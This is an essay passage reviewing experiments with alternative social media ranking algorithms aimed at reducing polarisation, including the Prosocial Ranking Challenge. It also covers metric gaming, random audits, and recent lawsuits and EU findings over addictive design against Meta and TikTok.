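Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested moving hostile posts down the feed instead, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, later published in *Science*. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working together. The researchers' browser extension moved posts with at least four of these features far down one group's feed. In a parallel experiment,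 it added such posts to another group's feed.

After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their comparison group did, while people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. These estimates are very uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But chance is a less likely explanation because seeing fewer posts and seeing more had opposite effects in the two experiments.

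Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and think any effect would be small. But people with the less hostile feed liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the comparison group, and reshared 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. These differences could be due to chance, since that experiment had only 727 people, and the experiment was too small to rule out a fall of about a sixth in likes, which would matter to a company.

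### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied these algorithms to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on their computers for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 participants each received one of the five algorithms or kept the platforms' normal ranking.

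| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Lower, not significant |
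| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. It has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth.

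The result is statistically significant but fragile by itself, because the researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. Ten unrelated tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The result is more convincing because all five algorithms shifted polarisation in the same direction and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

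The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warm towards their own party. Lower affective polarisation is itself a proxy for a healthier democracy, and a platform that optimised for it could succeed by making everyone dislike both parties. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which suggests that such general dislike did not develop here.

The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy towards the other side, support for political violence or beliefs about how many others support it. People also did not know more about the news, even when the algorithm, which was designed to increase their knowledge, had added news to their feeds.

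People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and may have removed posts they valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered existing posts. It reduced polarisation about as much as Add News did, with no significant decline in people's experience, so it looks like the best of the five.

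### Was engagement sacrificed?

The paper's full title refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Participants spent an average of 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement.

Stafford notes in *Another algorithm is possible* that, despite the paper's headline, engagement fell on two of the three platforms, though he describes the average as constant. He speculates that X had pushed infuriating content so far that the new algorithms came as a relief, while Facebook and Reddit had not yet reached that point. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in its own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it does not know why the pattern occurred.

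Stafford's reading fits the figures better than the paper's title does, but an average across platforms tells the companies little, because Meta would bear the loss on Facebook and could not offset it with a gain on X. The results support the weaker claim in the paper's abstract, that the two goals do not *necessarily* conflict, since four of the five algorithms seemed to increase use on X. The extension also did not cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effect on a company's total engagement remains unknown.

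The team expects that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, because it would then work on phones too, less polarised users would share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists would have an incentive to write more constructively. The first two expectations are reasonable. The third assumes that writers would improve their posts rather than learn which phrases the algorithm rewards.

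### When people prefer the misleading feed

An experiment by Jason Burton and his colleagues shows how surveys can favour the wrong ranking. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. The researchers used those votes to build three-post feeds for 1,000 other people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading them.

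One study compared five ways of ranking posts in a feed. People shown posts that their own political side had approved of, much as a personalised engagement feed would do, ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people with any other feed. Yet they rated those posts as more insightful. A platform that chose its ranking by asking users which posts were insightful would therefore have picked the one that left them with the least accurate beliefs. A bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. A feed that favoured posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate did improve their accuracy compared with random and engagement-based feeds.

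Reading a feed of three posts is very different from scrolling for years, and people may soon forget what they read in one sitting. But the experiment measured accuracy separately from approval, which few tests on real platforms do.

### Weakening the pressure

A regulator that cannot find a better proxy can try to reduce the incentive to game the existing one, for example by hiding like counts. An Instagram study found that hiding them reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on general well-being. The ranking formula still uses likes even when counts are hidden, so creators who want reach have a reason to seek them.

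The default setting made a large difference to how many people went without like counts. According to a Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts court case, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the counts when they had to switch them off themselves. When the company hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. The rest turned them back on, so many people apparently wanted to see them.

Limits on reach also have a mixed record. In 2020 Meta removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues found that these users saw less untrustworthy content but also learned less about the news, and their political attitudes did not change (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). When Brady and colleagues tried limiting frequent posters on Bluesky, the limit demoted constructive posts along with toxic ones.

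*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) sets out further options and their drawbacks, using arguments and examples rather than trials. One option is to use several measures, which helps when gaming one of them hurts another. In the earlier example, an hour on quality earns a creator 1 click and an hour on bait earns 2. Suppose a survey adds a point for each hour on quality and subtracts one for each hour on bait. If the platform weights clicks and survey points equally, quality earns 2 an hour and bait earns 1, so the creator chooses quality. But the regulator has to protect each extra measure from gaming too. If an hour spent begging for good ratings adds 3 survey points, begging becomes the creator's best choice.

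Secrecy prevents people from aiming at a measure until they work out what it is. Manheim warns that they work it out sooner when a regulator reuses the measure, which may be a problem for platforms because they reward creators every second through their feeds. Secrecy also makes it harder for creators to see whether a platform is treating them fairly. A regulator can choose the measure or its weights at random after people have acted, as when an exam covers only some of the syllabus, but people may see this as unfair and be less motivated.

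Another option is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it, which removes the reason to push a score to extremes. However, the standard can itself become a target. Manheim cites limits on airline crews' working hours. Airlines began to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may now work more than before.

The evidence for random audits is stronger, although it comes from outside social media. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a trial described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat a random sample of the measurements.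 Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the repeated measurements achieved alone.

### Courts and regulators

Platform operators may know of a repair but have no reason to adopt it, and legal action can give them one. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed this verdict and another in New Mexico the day before.

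The Los Angeles award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, contesting the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

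Meta's revenue in 2024 was roughly $160 billion, or about $6 million every 20 minutes. The award alone will change little, but the verdict could matter a great deal if it survives the appeal and other claimants win too.

Possible penalties in the European Union are far larger. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law with features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine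 could be around $11 billion.

On 10 July the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and says that Meta did not assess the risks adequately or deal with them effectively. Meta replied that the findings overlooked the steps it had taken to protect teenagers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission issues preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram's design breaches EU*, 2026). Preliminary findings impose no fine, and a company can contest them before the Commission decides.

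*Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks in screen time and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". It calls the legal basis for this contestable. The figures on hidden like counts suggest that changing a default can reach many people who would never change the setting themselves.

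Officials can easily check whether autoplay is off. It would be much harder to check whether a recommender is less engagement-oriented, because they would first have to choose how to measure that. For example, a company could lower the weight of likes but raise the weight of a prediction that depends heavily on likes.

The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. In their own *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) call for an ambitious law because they see addictive design as a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. On that view, banning one addictive feature at a time would leave companies with the same reason to invent others.

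### Who would adopt a repair that costs money?

Some repairs should need no law because they eventually benefit the company that makes them. Facebook's quality scores reduced activity in the first month but had increased it somewhat after two years. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies often tie staff bonuses and promotions to engagement, and that most do not run tests that withhold new features for longer than a quarter. A team can therefore reject a change that would have benefited its employer later.

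The Institute sees more promise in companies that do not depend on conventional advertising, such as those with paying subscribers. But subscriptions do not solve the problem of harm to others, since a subscriber may happily pay for a feed that misleads them about their political opponents.

Users could also choose a better feed for themselves. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building recommendation software for Bluesky and related apps, where people can pick their own algorithm. This avoids having to persuade a large company, but most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few per cent of their users tried any ranking control beyond following accounts, and the people who choose a calmer feed may be those who need it least.

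Repairs that lower revenue even in the long run are the hardest to get adopted. Burton and his colleagues suggest that these may require regulation. The Facebook results from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge may be an example, since use was still lower over a six-month experiment.

### Gaming the new measure

Few of these trials show how people would game a repair, because the people writing the posts did not know about it. If a platform announced that it would promote compassion and reasoning, a campaign could ask a language model to rewrite its attacks as sad personal stories. The automated score that Brady and colleagues used to find constructive posts let some outrage through even when nobody was trying to fool it.

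A bridging rule that counts real approval from both sides is harder to game through wording. To game it, a campaign needs accounts that pass as supporters of the other side. The market in fake GitHub stars suggests that someone would sell such accounts, but they would probably cost more than accounts used to star projects because they would first have to build up a believable political history.

Manheim advises regulators to imagine how people will game a measure before they introduce it, and to schedule reviews for afterwards. A platform could model such a review on the repeated measurements in Gujarat. It could ask a random sample of readers what they think of the posts its classifier scores highest, and keep their answers out of the ranking formula. If the scores rose while readers' opinions of the posts worsened, creators would probably have learned to raise their scores without improving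 their posts.
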